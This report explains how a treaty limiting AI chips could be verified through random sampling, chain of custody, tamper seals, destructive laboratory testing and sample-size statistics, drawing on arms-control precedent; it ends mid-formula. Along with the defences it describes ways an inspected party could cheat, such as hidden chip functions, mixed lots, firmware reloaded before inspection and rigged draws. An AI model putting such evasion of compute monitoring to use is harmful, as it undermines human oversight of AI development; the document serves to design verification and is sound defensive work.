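# Checking AI chips against a treaty by sampling, destructive testing and laboratory re-testing

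## What inspectors would check in an AI chip, and what could be hidden

An AI chip is a processor designed mainly for the arithmetic behind artificial intelligence, especially multiplying large tables of numbers. Developers of the most capable AI models need thousands of these chips, which are expensive and made by only a handful of firms. Several proposals for international agreements on AI would therefore regulate the chips. An agreement could limit how fast a chip may compute, or require every chip to contain a certain feature, such as a unique identifier or a secure log of its work. The governments that signed it would want to know whether real chips match the declared ones. Inspectors could find out, up to a point, by drawing a sample of chips, testing some while they run, taking others apart to examine under a microscope, and sending disputed cases to independent laboratories.

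The inspecting party is the state or international body that checks, and the inspected party is the one whose chips it checks. Some papers call them the Verifier and the Prover.

Public sources show no agreement in force in October 2026 that gives anyone the right to inspect AI chips. The closest thing to a negotiation is a dialogue between the United States and China. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, Washington announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Axios, "U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions", September 2026). The next exchange is due by November. The dialogue has not yet publicly produced a limit on chips or a method of verifying one.

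Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty article by article in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US organisation that wants governments to halt work on AI far beyond human ability. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition, and a technical body would coordinate the monitoring. It is a proposal by researchers, who say that the political will for it is missing. Anyone assessing how well chip inspections would work has to piece the answer together from such proposals, from experiments in hardware security, and from arms control and national trade rules.

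### From a written description to a packaged chip

Engineers first describe a chip in text, using a hardware description language to specify what the circuit should do at each tick of its clock. Software translates this text into a netlist, a list of the circuit elements and the connections between them. Other software then places the elements and routes the wires to produce the layout, a geometric drawing of every layer of the chip.

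These translations use 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores in parallel for a single modern design, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND. The paper adds that the software may not produce the same result twice. An inspector who reruns the tools on the declared text therefore can't count on getting the declared drawing, even if the designer was honest.

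The layout goes to a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other firms' designs. The foundry turns the layout into masks, plates that carry the pattern of each layer, and uses them to print the circuit onto a silicon wafer, with transistors at the bottom and wiring above. Modern chips can have up to 100 layers. Each wafer holds many copies of the circuit, which are cut apart into dies. Testers discard the dies that don't work, but they can often use a partly faulty one by permanently switching off its bad units, for instance by blowing microscopic fuses. A packaging plant then mounts the die beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which hold the data the chip is working on, and seals everything into one package. The chip also needs firmware, the low-level software that starts it and controls its basic behaviour. Some firmware is stored in read-only memory during manufacture, and the maker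 can update the rest later.

A departure from the declared design can enter at almost any of these steps, and the step determines what trace it leaves. If an engineer writes it into the original text, it carries through every later step, so the netlist, layout and silicon all match. If someone adds circuitry to the layout afterwards, the layout no longer matches the text. Foundry staff can alter a mask, which changes every die printed from it. A packaging plant can fit more or faster memory than declared. Testers can leave fuses intact. Someone can change the firmware years later, in a data centre, without opening the package.

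Very little of this is visible from outside the chip. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, inspectors at the gates of former missile plants could weigh departing vehicles and X-ray some of them. Scher and colleagues cite this as a precedent for monitoring chip factories, but they concede that chips are harder to inspect because their exterior reveals little about their function and capabilities. A banned type of missile has a characteristic size, whereas a chip with twice the permitted memory bandwidth can look the same as a legal one.

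### What a treaty could demand

The simplest rule to state is a performance ceiling, an agreed upper limit on a chip's computing rate, memory bandwidth or links to other chips. Scher and colleagues would let the technical body restrict all of these, as well as numerical precision. The limits are meant to allow inference (running a finished model) while blocking the training of new models. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, give the example of 128 chips with fast links among themselves and a very slow link to everything else. The slow link can carry text in and out, but not the far larger streams of corrections that chips exchange when they train a model together.

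A ceiling like this could be set by the silicon, a blown fuse, firmware or just a slow network cable. The difference matters a great deal because the draft agreement describes limits on how chips operate, and a chip held back only by firmware still contains all the capability the treaty is meant to keep out of use.

The obvious way to cheat on a limit on computing power is to declare false chip specifications. The draft measures computing power in units of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip that performs 989 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, and requires clusters of more than 16 units to be in declared, monitored facilities. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take about two years to reach the size of training run that the draft prohibits. If an owner declared chips at half their true speed, a cluster equivalent to 32 H100s would count as 16, escape monitoring,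 and reach that size in about one year. Baker and colleagues see the same danger for any method that adds up how much computing a data centre has done. They suggest comparing new chips with known ones, which gives an approximate answer, or working out the true speed from scans of the circuit and a separate measurement of its clock speed.

A treaty could also require every chip to contain a particular mechanism. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, imagine states agreeing to build only chips with certain governance mechanisms and then inspecting the factories. One candidate is a circuit that proves where the chip is. As Scher and Thiergart describe it, the chip answers messages from servers around the world, and the delay of each answer indicates how far away the chip can be. The scheme depends on a secret key inside the chip, and anyone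 who extracts it can fake the chip's location. Inspectors would therefore have to establish that the mechanism is there, that it works and that it resists tampering. Baker and colleagues point out that a security circuit could be correct in every detail and still be a decoy, because the rest of the chip doesn't depend on it.

A treaty might forbid certain chip functions as well as require certain mechanisms. Wasil and colleagues discuss chips that detect and report forbidden uses, including specific operations that a chip is not authorised to perform. They cite Nvidia's LHR graphics cards, which used firmware and drivers to detect whether their owners were mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum, but note that an owner could modify the firmware and drivers. A more basic problem for inspectors is that they would have to show that a forbidden function is absent across billions of transistors, which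 is harder than finding a required mechanism.

A unique identifier is much easier to check. The draft agreement requires each party to hand over a register of its larger clusters within 120 days and update it at least every 90 days. The register must give the location, type, quantity and interconnects of the chips, and their serial numbers "where available". Wasil and colleagues would have inspectors catalogue the identifiers in a data centre and compare them with the declared inventory. A matching number shows that a listed chip is where it should be, but is no evidence of what the chip contains. Inspectors would also need a list of this kind to draw a sample from.

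The proposals contain little detail on sampling. Wasil and colleagues suggest in one sentence that inspectors at a factory check a sample of chips, perhaps midway through production, for the right mechanisms, but they give no sample size or test. Baker and colleagues go further and propose delayering a random sample, which means removing a chip's layers one by one and imaging each. Scher and colleagues do not provide for sampling chips. They would monitor production from the fabrication of logic and memory through testing, packaging and assembly, but they leave the methods to an unwritten annex.

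Two of their clauses, as written, would get in the way of sampling. The first bars parties from destroying AI chips without oversight and requires an approved method and a certificate for each destruction, so a laboratory that takes chips apart would need its own procedure. The second bars inspectors from carrying electronic storage devices out of a training facility. An H100 package includes 80 gigabytes of memory, so negotiators would have to settle whether it counts as a storage device before inspectors could remove the first sample.

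### Who is hiding something from whom

People who worry about hidden features in chips have two quite different worries, and the literature on one doesn't automatically help with the other.

One possibility is that the chip's owner hides something from the inspectors, such as a speed higher than declared or an off switch in the logging circuit. The owner knows about it, benefits from it, and controls the building, the power supply and the staff whom the inspectors meet.

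In the other, a supplier hides something from the owner. This is usually called a hardware Trojan, a malicious function built into the circuit that typically waits for a trigger, such as a particular input, a date or an operating condition. Here the owner wants the tester to find the Trojan, so will provide the design files, as many chips as the laboratory wants and unlimited time.

Under a treaty, both worries could apply to the same chip. If a country runs imported chips that contain a required mechanism, the inspecting party may fear that the owner has disabled it, while the owner may fear that it does more than the supplier admits. Scher and colleagues list remote deactivation among the possible on-chip measures, which would let the coalition's governing council switch off chips whose compliance nobody can verify. The inspecting party would see this as a safeguard, but a defence ministry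 in the inspected state would probably call it a backdoor, and might want its own laboratory to examine the same circuit to find out what else it can do. The neutral term for both cases is "hidden function", meaning circuitry or firmware that does something the declared design does not state.

Baker and colleagues argue that strict hardware checks matter most for equipment that the inspected party operates and that comes from suppliers the inspecting party doesn't trust. The inspecting party has easier options for its own monitoring devices. It can buy them from a supplier it trusts, or run the same calculation on devices from several suppliers and compare the answers. It can't do either for AI chips that the inspected party has already bought and installed.

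### Distrusting the manufacturer or the designer

If the designer is honest but the foundry is not, the declared layout reliably describes what the chip should be. Inspectors can then compare the silicon with the layout and treat any circuitry the layout doesn't show as suspect. This may be slow and expensive, but it has a clear standard of success.

If the designer is dishonest, inspectors cannot rely on that standard, because the layout itself may include the hidden function and the silicon would then match it perfectly. According to Baker and colleagues, inspectors must verify that the manufactured layout matches the claimed one, that the claimed layout corresponds to the claimed netlist with no added analogue circuitry, and that the claimed design is itself free of backdoors. The paper lists matching a scanned layout to the original hardware description as an open research problem. Designers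 also normally hold the authority to sign firmware updates, so a designer who keeps that authority could alter an approved chip after the inspection. The inspecting party therefore needs a way to revoke the signing keys.

Hardware security researchers have often studied the easier case, in which the designer is trusted and the manufacturer is not. That assumption is natural for a firm that sends its layouts abroad, but it may be wrong for a treaty between rival states, because a government could coordinate the designer, foundry, data centre and user against the inspectors. Many of the computer security experts Baker and colleagues interviewed said this was far from the threats they normally consider. Detection rates from published experiments may therefore not carry over to treaty inspections, since a method that does well with an honest design for comparison may do much worse without one.

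The likelihood of such collusion depends on whose chips are being inspected. According to Scher and colleagues, Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, the Taiwanese foundry TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, and two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory. A conspiracy along that supply chain would have to involve several countries and include firms with a lot to lose. In China's emerging domestic supply chain, by contrast, one government could in principle instruct every firm. The same would be true of any other state that designed and manufactured its chips domestically.

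### In every chip, or only in some

The last distinction is between design-wide changes, which are present in every chip of a lot, and selective changes, which are present in only some. A lot is a set of chips that the inspected party declares to be alike and from which inspectors draw one sample.

With a design-wide change, every chip contains the evidence, so inspectors can put all their effort into examining a few very thoroughly. Comparing chips with each other won't reveal the change, and neither will comparing them with a reference chip (one that inspectors trust to match the declared design) if that chip came from the same altered production. With a selective change, those comparisons become useful, but a thorough examination of one chip will probably miss the change. The chance of finding it depends on how many chips inspectors draw and how many the cheater has altered.

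A cheater who alters the circuit in only part of a lot needs a second set of masks or some other separate treatment of certain wafers, which is expensive and involves more people who might reveal the cheating. Giving some chips different memory at the packaging stage is cheaper, and giving them different firmware costs almost nothing.

| Where the departure is | Does the chip match the declared design? | Do chips in the lot match one another? | What could expose it |
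|---|---|---|---|
| Written into the declared design | Yes | Yes | Analysis of the design itself |
| Added to the layout or masks used for the whole lot | No | Yes | Close comparison of one chip with the declared layout |
| Separate masks or different memory for part of the lot | Only some chips do | No | Comparison of enough chips to include an altered one |
| Firmware replaced after the inspection | The silicon does | Perhaps not | Repeated or continuous checks on chips in service |

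Some of the most attractive ways to cheat don't fit into a single row of the table. For example, a designer could put extra computing units into every die, have the testers switch them off in most chips, and leave them running in a few hundred that go to a secret project. Every chip would then contain the extra circuitry, but only those few hundred would violate the treaty. An inspector who images a single chip would find the extra units, but the inspected party could plausibly call them spares, which makers of large chips include so that they can sell dies with a few defects. To get any further, the inspectors would have to know which chips have the units switched on.

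## Drawing a random sample and keeping it intact

Tests on ten chips are evidence about ten thousand only if the inspected party could not choose or guess which ten the inspectors would take. A factory that samples its own products rarely has to worry about this, because it has no motive to rig the sample. Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, treated the arms control case as a game against an opponent who may tamper with the items before sampling in order to lower the chance of detection.

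A rough procedure for AI chips would start with the inspected party declaring a lot with its serial numbers and committing itself to the list. The two sides would then draw numbers at random, and the inspected party would produce the chips with those numbers. Inspectors would confirm that these are the right chips, seal them and send them to a laboratory, where both sides would watch the seals being removed. One weak step is enough to spoil the sample, because even a perfect draw doesn't help if someone swaps the chips on the way to the laboratory.

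### What belongs in one lot

A finding about one chip is evidence about the rest of its lot only if the manufacturer made them all the same way. The chips in a lot should therefore have the same mask set, foundry, packaging run, memory supplier, fuse settings and firmware version.

Suppose a firm declares 10,000 chips as one lot, but 1,000 of them come from a revised mask set and contain a hidden function. If inspectors draw three chips at random and delayer them, there is a 73 percent chance that none is a revised chip (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). If the revised chips had been a separate lot, any chip drawn from it would have contained the hidden function.

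Mixed lots also make comparisons between chips less reliable. Two revisions of a chip look different under a microscope, and may draw slightly different amounts of power, for innocent reasons. A laboratory that doesn't know it is testing two revisions will raise false alarms, and after enough of them its staff may start to dismiss real differences.

An inspected party with something to hide would want its lots to be large and mixed. It could also declare hundreds of tiny lots, each needing its own sample, until the inspectors run out of time or money. The agreement should therefore set lot boundaries using production records, such as mask numbers, wafer runs and packaging dates. Inspectors would still have to check some of those records at the factory, because a forged record can make two lots look like one.

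### Fixing the list before the draw

The easiest way to keep an altered chip out of the sample is to leave it off the list. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes two checks that together make this risky. Inspectors can pick identifiers from the list and ask to see the chips, which exposes missing chips. They can also count the chips in a server room, read the identifiers of a few and look for them on the list, which exposes chips the owner never declared.

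*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes an international directory of who owns each chip, based on a chain of custody that starts with the wafer. The last holder would be responsible for anything that goes missing on the way. Inspectors could then compare the owner's list with a record that the owner didn't write.

The inspected party must commit to the list before anyone knows which numbers will be drawn. Otherwise it could wait for the draw and then assign the drawn numbers to chips it knows to be clean. The simplest way to commit is to hand over the list. If the locations are sensitive, the inspected party can at first hand over only a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from the whole list. Changing a single serial number would change the hash, so the inspectors can later check whether the list they receive is the original.

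Someone the inspectors trust has to see the whole list. If the inspected party disclosed only the drawn entries, it could enter some clean chips twice and leave the altered ones out, and the total would still match a count of the chips in the building.

Neither side should make the draw alone. If the inspectors choose, the inspected party may suspect them of picking a particular machine for intelligence reasons, and if the inspected party chooses, the sample is worthless. A standard method from cryptography lets both contribute. Each side secretly picks a number and gives the other a hash of it. After exchanging hashes, both sides reveal their numbers, check them against the hashes and add them up. Say the lot has 10,000 chips and the numbers are 7,312 and 4,905. The sum is 12,217, and subtracting 10,000 gives chip 2,217. As long as at least one side picks its number at random and keeps it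 secret until the reveal, every chip is equally likely to be drawn.

In practice the numbers would have to be much longer, because a computer can hash all 10,000 candidates in an instant and discover the other side's choice. The two sides can then use an agreed program to turn the sum into as many chip numbers as the sample needs, and each can rerun the program to check the result.

In this method, whoever reveals second knows the outcome before revealing, and can claim a computer failure and ask for another draw. If the inspectors had a 90 percent chance of catching a violation, allowing one retry would cut it to 81 percent, because both draws would have to include an altered chip. The agreement should therefore treat a refusal to reveal as a failed inspection.

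### From the drawn number to the laboratory

Baker calls the next stage a "tampering detection inspection". Inspectors name a random sample of chips by their identifiers, the operator gives them access, and the inspectors check the chips for tampering. He would hold these inspections at data centres and storage sites, including soon after production, and back them up with video surveillance and human sources. He presents this as an illustration of what arms control methods could do, and says explicitly that it is not a policy suggestion.

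Baker thinks these inspections, combined with checks for chips at secret sites, could reach a detection probability of at least 90 percent. That estimate depends on having a test that can identify a tampered chip, and he lists developing such tests among the preparations still to be made.

The inspected party will want as much time as possible between the draw and the handover, because its staff could use it to swap a drawn chip for a clean one or reload approved firmware. Baker wants inspections at short notice and at random times. He cites as a precedent the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites. Its inspectors used to give 24 hours' notice, but states that accept its Additional Protocol now allow access within two hours, or less in exceptional circumstances.

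Two hours is still plenty of time to reload firmware, so inspectors would do better to draw the numbers on the premises, with a colleague watching each exit. Even then, the operator could reload the firmware on every chip as soon as the inspectors ask for entry. Shavit similarly warns that an owner could put off installing the required firmware until shortly before an inspection, and suggests that chips report their firmware version remotely at an earlier date.

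The operator might also claim that a drawn chip left the building the day before. To prevent this, Baker proposes that sites be required to hold chips for a minimum period between receiving them and shipping them on. His proposal is for inspections that look for diverted chips, by analogy with the IAEA's "mailbox declarations", but a sample meant for the laboratory needs the same protection. A chip that the operator reports as lost or broken should count as unexplained, because the sample is no longer random if the operator can offer a substitute.

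In Shavit's scheme, inspectors first compare the chip's serial number with the one they asked for, to confirm that it is the chip drawn and that the owner hasn't secretly sold it. They then read its log. Every chip runs firmware that occasionally records a fingerprint of the AI model in its memory, and the inspectors compare these fingerprints with the owner's account of its training runs. Finally, they check whether anyone has physically tampered with the logging mechanism. Shavit expects most hardware attacks to leave damage that is nearly impossible to hide, especially if the chip has tamper-evident packaging.

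All of this can happen at the owner's site or at a neutral one. Shavit thinks owners who worry about security may prefer to send the chips out rather than let inspectors in, and points out that the chips usually sit in servers that are easy to remove. The owner's staff can take out sensitive parts, such as storage, before the servers leave. If no one watches them, they could easily change something else at the same time, so inspectors should observe the removal and seal the server immediately afterwards. Inspectors should also make sure the log stays with the chip, because one of Shavit's options is to keep it in permanent memory on the chip.

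A matching serial number is weak proof of identity if the manufacturer is helping the owner, since a manufacturer can give two chips the same number. A secret key inside the chip is better proof, because inspectors can send the chip a fresh random number that only a chip with the right key can sign. But *ZTEE*, an essay on secure hardware from the cryptocurrency research organisation Flashbots, warns that manufacturers commonly generate the key outside the chip and then burn it in, so they can keep a copy. In the alternatives it describes, the chip creates the key with its own random number generator or derives it from tiny manufacturing variations that nobody can reproduce. If the inspecting party records the matching public key when the chip enters the list, a substitute will fail the check later.

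Once inspectors have confirmed a chip's identity, they need a seal that nobody can open and replace unnoticed. Norway and the United Kingdom (2010) described a cheap one, which they tested in a 2009 exercise on dismantling nuclear weapons. The inspectors mixed ordinary glitter into an adhesive and applied it to seals that the host had supplied. The glitter settled in a random pattern, which the inspectors photographed so that they could check the seal against the photograph later. To hide a broken seal, the host would have had to reproduce the position of every speck.

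A seal protects only the place where it is attached, so an intact seal on a box's lid means very little if the back panel can be removed. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2015) describes a follow-up exercise in 2010 in which the inspectors couldn't judge how well the seals would work because the host refused, for security reasons, to explain how its containers were built. This problem is easy to avoid for chips, because the construction of a transport box isn't secret and the two sides can design it together.

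During transport, Baker would use video cameras, GPS devices and vehicle security. These guard against the inspected party, which may want to swap the sample. The inspected party also has reason to worry, because the inspectors could damage a chip, plant evidence or copy a valuable design. Both sides should therefore put their own seals on the box and escort it, and a second sealed set of chips should stay behind in case of a dispute.

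At the laboratory, both sides compare the seals with the photographs before anyone opens the box. Staff should then have the chip sign one more random number, on camera, because it can't sign after they take it apart.

### Factory, warehouse, data centre or border

Where inspectors draw the sample determines which kinds of cheating it can reveal.

| Place | Advantage | What could make the sample misleading |
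|---|---|---|
| Foundry or packaging plant | Production records define the lot, and the chips contain no user data | Someone alters the chips or their firmware after they leave |
| Storage site | The chips are idle, boxed and easy to seal | The owner mixes lots, or ships chips out before the inspectors arrive |
| Data centre | The chips are in the state in which the owner uses them | Staff restore approved firmware or exchange servers before the handover |
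| Border | The importing state can open consignments meant for its own market | The exporter sends altered chips by another route |

An advantage of sampling at factories is that there are few of them. In 2023, Shavit counted fewer than two dozen that could make chips at 14 nanometres or below, the range used for efficient AI training chips. But a die fresh from the foundry doesn't yet have its memory stacks or final firmware, and Flashbots estimates that as many as ten parties may get access to a chip during packaging, testing and delivery.

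Sampling in a data centre avoids this problem but disrupts the owner's work. For a rough estimate of the costs, Baker assumed that examining one chip would put 100 chips out of use for a day. Moving the chips to a central site, though, would save inspectors' time. Shavit thinks one inspector could check at least 1,000 chips a year, especially at such a site.

It would make sense to take chips for dismantling from storage straight after packaging, when the lot is still together and nobody needs the chips yet. Inspectors in data centres could then concentrate on what may have changed since, especially the firmware, the seals and the identity of each chip. Sampling at the border is mainly useful to a state that imports chips and had no access to the factory.

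### Dismantling some copies and using the others

Destructive tests leave the chip unusable. Arms control researchers have faced a similar problem with their own instruments. A detector that has measured a nuclear warhead may contain secrets, so the host won't let inspectors take it home and open it, but unless they can open it, they have no reason to believe its readings.

In *Random Selection as a Confidence Building Tool*, MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, proposed a solution. The host presents several identical copies of the instrument. The inspectors randomly choose one for the measurement and at least one other to take home, where they can take it apart at leisure. If the copies are identical, whatever the inspectors find in the one they take home is also true of the one used for the measurement.

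To calculate how much protection this gives, suppose there are five copies, the inspectors use one and dismantle another in their laboratory, and dismantling always exposes an alteration. The host succeeds only if the copy used is altered and the copy dismantled is clean.

- With one altered copy out of five, the host succeeds 20 percent of the time.
- With two or three, it succeeds 30 percent of the time.
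- With four, the figure falls back to 20 percent.
- With all five altered, it never succeeds.

If the inspectors dismantle two copies instead of one, the host's best chance drops from 30 to 20 percent. The same reasoning applies to AI chips if the inspectors make their choice before the chips go into service. A data centre's owner can also use this method to check a monitoring device that the inspectors supply, by picking which copy to install and which to dismantle.

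The copies must stay identical after selection, so someone has to guard them. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, described who guards which copy. The two sides design the instrument together, and the host checks several copies for leaks of secret information. The host guards the copy used for the measurement from that check until the inspection. The inspectors also guard it from the moment of selection, and they guard the copy they take home until it reaches their laboratory. Spares stay under joint seal. MacArthur and colleagues acknowledged that random selection does not solve the problem of trust by itself. It gives inspectors more time and freedom for their tests but makes custody harder. They recommended building instruments from modules small enough to ship but large enough for the inspectors to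 keep track of.

Norway and the United Kingdom have tried out parts of this. For a 2009 exercise in which Norway played a nuclear-armed state and the United Kingdom sent the inspectors, they designed a radiation detector with an "information barrier". It shows a green light if a container holds the declared material and a red one if it doesn't, then deletes the data. Each country built a prototype. Before use, the inspectors could ask the host to replace any module, and could then examine the rejected module. Both prototypes worked in the exercise, but the inspectors did not authenticate the equipment the host supplied.

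The countries swapped roles for the 2010 exercise. According to a presentation by the UK government (2012), the host again supplied and operated the equipment but agreed to random selection and confirmatory inspection. The published lessons are mostly about how little the inspectors could find out. The inspectors received no plans of the building, misunderstood what it was for and left without a workable inspection strategy. Five years later, Norway and the United Kingdom still described authenticating equipment and keeping custody of it as elaborate and time-consuming, and called their information barrier a research tool.

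Physicists later used random selection differently. As Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Nuclear Science* describes, the host loads neutron detectors with secret starting counts, and the inspector decides just before the test which detectors to use on a trusted reference warhead and which on the warhead under inspection. If the host had loaded different counts to disguise a fake, it couldn't be sure that each detector would be used on the intended warhead.

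The work closest to chip inspection is at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE). A presentation by AWE (2016) lists destructive and non-destructive testing, and the analysis of microcontrollers and reprogrammable chips, among its research on authenticating equipment. Those chips are far simpler than an AI chip. The Los Alamos researchers wrote in 2012 that people often invoked random selection but did not understand well how to do it in practice, and the exercises since 2009 give little reason to think that a treaty on AI chips could copy a finished procedure.

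### When the maker and the owner work together

In a treaty with many members, states that weren't present also have to believe the result. Shavit warns that a chipmaker and an owner could collude on firmware with a backdoor that disables the log. The same two parties could also collude to rig the sample.

Flashbots' *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming* records a cryptography workshop's discussion of how to prove to many strangers at once that a batch of secure chips contains no hardware Trojans. A buyer can't prove this to them by ordering a few extra chips and taking them apart, because the buyer may be colluding with the maker.

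Under one proposal, the maker would register the whole batch on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single party can secretly rewrite. A randomness beacon, a public source of unpredictable numbers, would then select the chips for destructive analysis, and the analysts would publish their results on the same ledger. Whistleblowers could put down a deposit to have a particular chip examined. Another random draw would assign the remaining chips to buyers, so the maker couldn't direct an altered chip to a chosen customer.

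To catch analysts who skip the inspection, the maker could commit to a secret list of deliberately altered chips and then plant them among the others. The participants recognized that this needs the maker's cooperation and may create new ways to cheat. They didn't settle what should happen if an analyst misses a planted chip or reports an alteration in a chip that isn't on the list.

They acknowledged that they had not arrived at a protocol. Their main concern was that the analysis destroys the chip, along with the key that proves its identity. An analyst can publish a picture of suspicious circuitry, but other people may be unable to confirm which chip it came from. They considered stopping the analysis halfway and keeping the remains, adding a watermark to the hardware, or doing the analysis in public, like a vote recount.

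In the later essay, Flashbots avoids the problem by assuming an imaging method that leaves the chip intact. A second randomly chosen analyst can then repeat any check that finds a fault, and some of the checks that don't. For destructive analysis, Flashbots tentatively suggests only microscopes that cryptographically authenticate their own images, since without some such safeguard a dishonest analyst could frame a manufacturer.

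Treaty negotiators could still use the random assignment of the remaining chips to buyers. If the buyers are independent of one another, this would make it harder for a manufacturer to send a few hundred altered chips to a secret project. A government that controls all the buyers could allow an honest draw and move the chips afterwards. Inspectors would then have to notice that chips with listed serial numbers were no longer where they should be.

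## How many chips must be tested

A random sample can miss a violation by chance, but inspectors can make that as unlikely as they like by testing more chips. The number they need depends heavily on the share of chips in the lot that are non-compliant and on how good the test is. For a given share, the size of the lot matters little.

Suppose a lot contains N = 10,000 chips, d = 100 are non-compliant, and the inspectors accept a b = 5 percent chance of finding none of those 100. That many non-compliant chips would be a serious violation under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. By their figures, 100 H100s could complete a training run large enough to be prohibited in about four months.

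### From the draw to the sample size

The first chip drawn is compliant with a probability of 9,900 in 10,000. If it is, 9,899 compliant chips remain among 9,999, and so on. For a sample of n chips, multiplying these fractions gives the exact chance of drawing only compliant ones:

chance of a miss = (N − d)/N × (N − d − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − d − n + 1)/(N − n + 1)

Statisticians call this the hypergeometric model. In the example, the chance of a miss is 36 percent after 100 draws, 13 percent after 200 and just under 5 percent after 294.

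This product is awkward to solve for n, but there is a good shortcut. Each non-compliant chip has a chance of n/N of being in the sample, so it stays out with a chance of 1 − n/N. If the 100 chips stayed out independently of one another, the chance that they all did so would be (1 − n/N)^d. Setting this equal to b and solving for n gives:

n = N(1 − b^(1/d))

For the example, the result is 295.1.

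A safeguards manual from the IAEA (1982) gives this formula for nuclear inspections, with d equal to M/x, where M is the amount of material that inspectors must not overlook and x is the amount in one item. In the manual's example, a fuel plant has 12,000 items, each containing 20 kilograms of uranium, and the inspectors want a 95 percent chance of noticing if 1,500 kilograms are missing. A thief would have to empty at least 75 items to take that much, so the formula gives a sample of 470 items.

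The manual always rounds up, so it would require 296 chips in the example. According to the manual, the shortcut makes samples slightly too large. A closer version, n = ½(1 − b^(1/d))(2N − d + 1), gives 294, the same as the exact calculation. Krieger and Burr examined the same gap for the IAEA in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, but for chips a difference of one or two hardly matters, so testing about 295 is enough.

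If a lot had a million chips and 1 percent of them were non-compliant, the inspectors would need to test 299 to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one non-compliant chip. They must test a much larger share of the lot when only a few chips are non-compliant. If there is only one among 10,000, they must test 9,500 to have the same chance of finding it.

They could also accept less certainty. The IAEA's current safeguards glossary lists 20, 50 and 90 percent as common levels for the desired detection probability. In the example, these would require testing 23, 70 and 228 chips. Raising the probability from 95 to 99 percent would bring the total to about 450.

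### Tests that miss some of the chips they are given

So far we have assumed a perfect test. A real test will flag a non-compliant chip only with some probability. This probability, the test sensitivity p, depends on the method and on what the inspected party has changed. The IAEA distinguishes "selection probability", the chance that the sample includes a defective item, from "identification probability", the chance that the measurement identifies it as defective. Detection requires both, so the IAEA warns in its glossary that inspections may fall short of their planned detection probability.

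With p included, inspectors can use another shortcut, which treats each draw as though the chip went back into the lot afterwards:

n = ln b / ln(1 − p × d/N)

If the test catches half of the non-compliant chips it is given, the shortcut gives a sample of 598 chips. The exact figure is 589, so the shortcut gives slightly more chips than necessary. Halving the test's sensitivity roughly doubles the sample.

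| Non-compliant chips in a lot of 10,000 | Sample needed with a perfect test | Sample needed if the test catches half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,500 | Impossible |
| 10 | 2,588 | About 5,180 |
| 100 | 294 | 589 |
| 1,000 | 29 | 59 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 5 |

*Exact sample sizes for a 95 percent detection probability, if the test misses chips independently of one another.*

The entry is "Impossible" because even testing all 10,000 chips would give only a 50 percent chance of catching a single non-compliant one. The same limit applies to larger violations if the test is poor enough. With 100 non-compliant chips and a sensitivity of 1 percent, testing every chip once would detect the violation only 63 percent of the time.

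The bottom row of the table describes a design-wide change, such as an extra circuit in all 10,000 chips. Testing one chip is enough if the test is perfect. If the test catches the circuit only half the time, five chips are enough, but only if its failures are random, for instance because of measurement noise.

A test can also fail for a reason that is the same in every chip, such as a microscope too coarse to show the circuit. Suppose the inspectors think there is a 50 percent chance that their microscope can show this kind of circuit. Their detection probability is then at most 50 percent, however many chips they image. For the selective change in 100 chips, a sample of 295 would give them about 48 percent (half of 95). They would do better to spend money on a different kind of test than on a larger sample.

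### The price of destroying the sample

AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, an overview from a research organisation that tracks AI hardware. At an assumed $30,000 per chip, the lot in the example is worth $300 million. The chips alone would then cost:

- $30,000 for one chip, enough to find a design-wide change with a perfect test
- $8.9 million for 295 chips
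- $17.9 million for 598 chips
- $285 million for 9,500 chips

Owners might accept losing 3 percent of a lot's value to destructive inspection once, but they would object if it happened every year. The laboratory work would be an additional cost. It therefore makes sense to take apart a handful of chips to look for changes present in every chip of a design, and to use non-destructive tests to look for changes made to only some chips.

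The IAEA has a similar problem, because its most precise measurements are too slow to use on every item in a sample. It uses a "nested" sampling plan, which divides the sample among two or three methods and keeps the number of the most precise measurements as low as possible. According to the 1982 manual, quick tests will catch a thief who empties a few containers, so a careful thief will take a little from many. A small number of precise measurements will then probably include one of the falsified containers. In the fuel plant, inspectors would need 470 quick tests. If those tests miss losses of less than a fifth of an item's content, a thief who stays below that level has to falsify at least 375 items, and 96 precise measurements are enough.

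The same reasoning applies to a performance ceiling. Suppose the violation in the example is 100 chips running at twice the permitted speed. A quick speed test on about 295 chips would probably expose it. If that test can't detect an excess below 10 percent, the inspected party could gain about the same computing power by running 1,000 chips almost 10 percent too fast. Precise speed measurements on only about 30 chips would probably catch this.

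This doesn't apply to hidden functions that cause harm without adding computing power. A circuit that falsifies a chip's log might be tiny, and the inspected party wouldn't have to put it into more chips to make up for its small size.

### Two estimates for the world's chips

Two calculations from 2023 apply this mathematics to AI chips. Both are about checking chips in use, and neither assumes that inspectors destroy them.

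Shavit wanted to know how many chips inspectors would have to check to catch a forbidden training run. Under his scheme, an inspector who draws one chip with an incriminating model fingerprint in its log has found the violation. His formula looks complicated, but with a few substitutions it turns into the shortcut from the example, with a factor for repeated inspections:

s = ln b / ln(1 − p × d/N) × R/T

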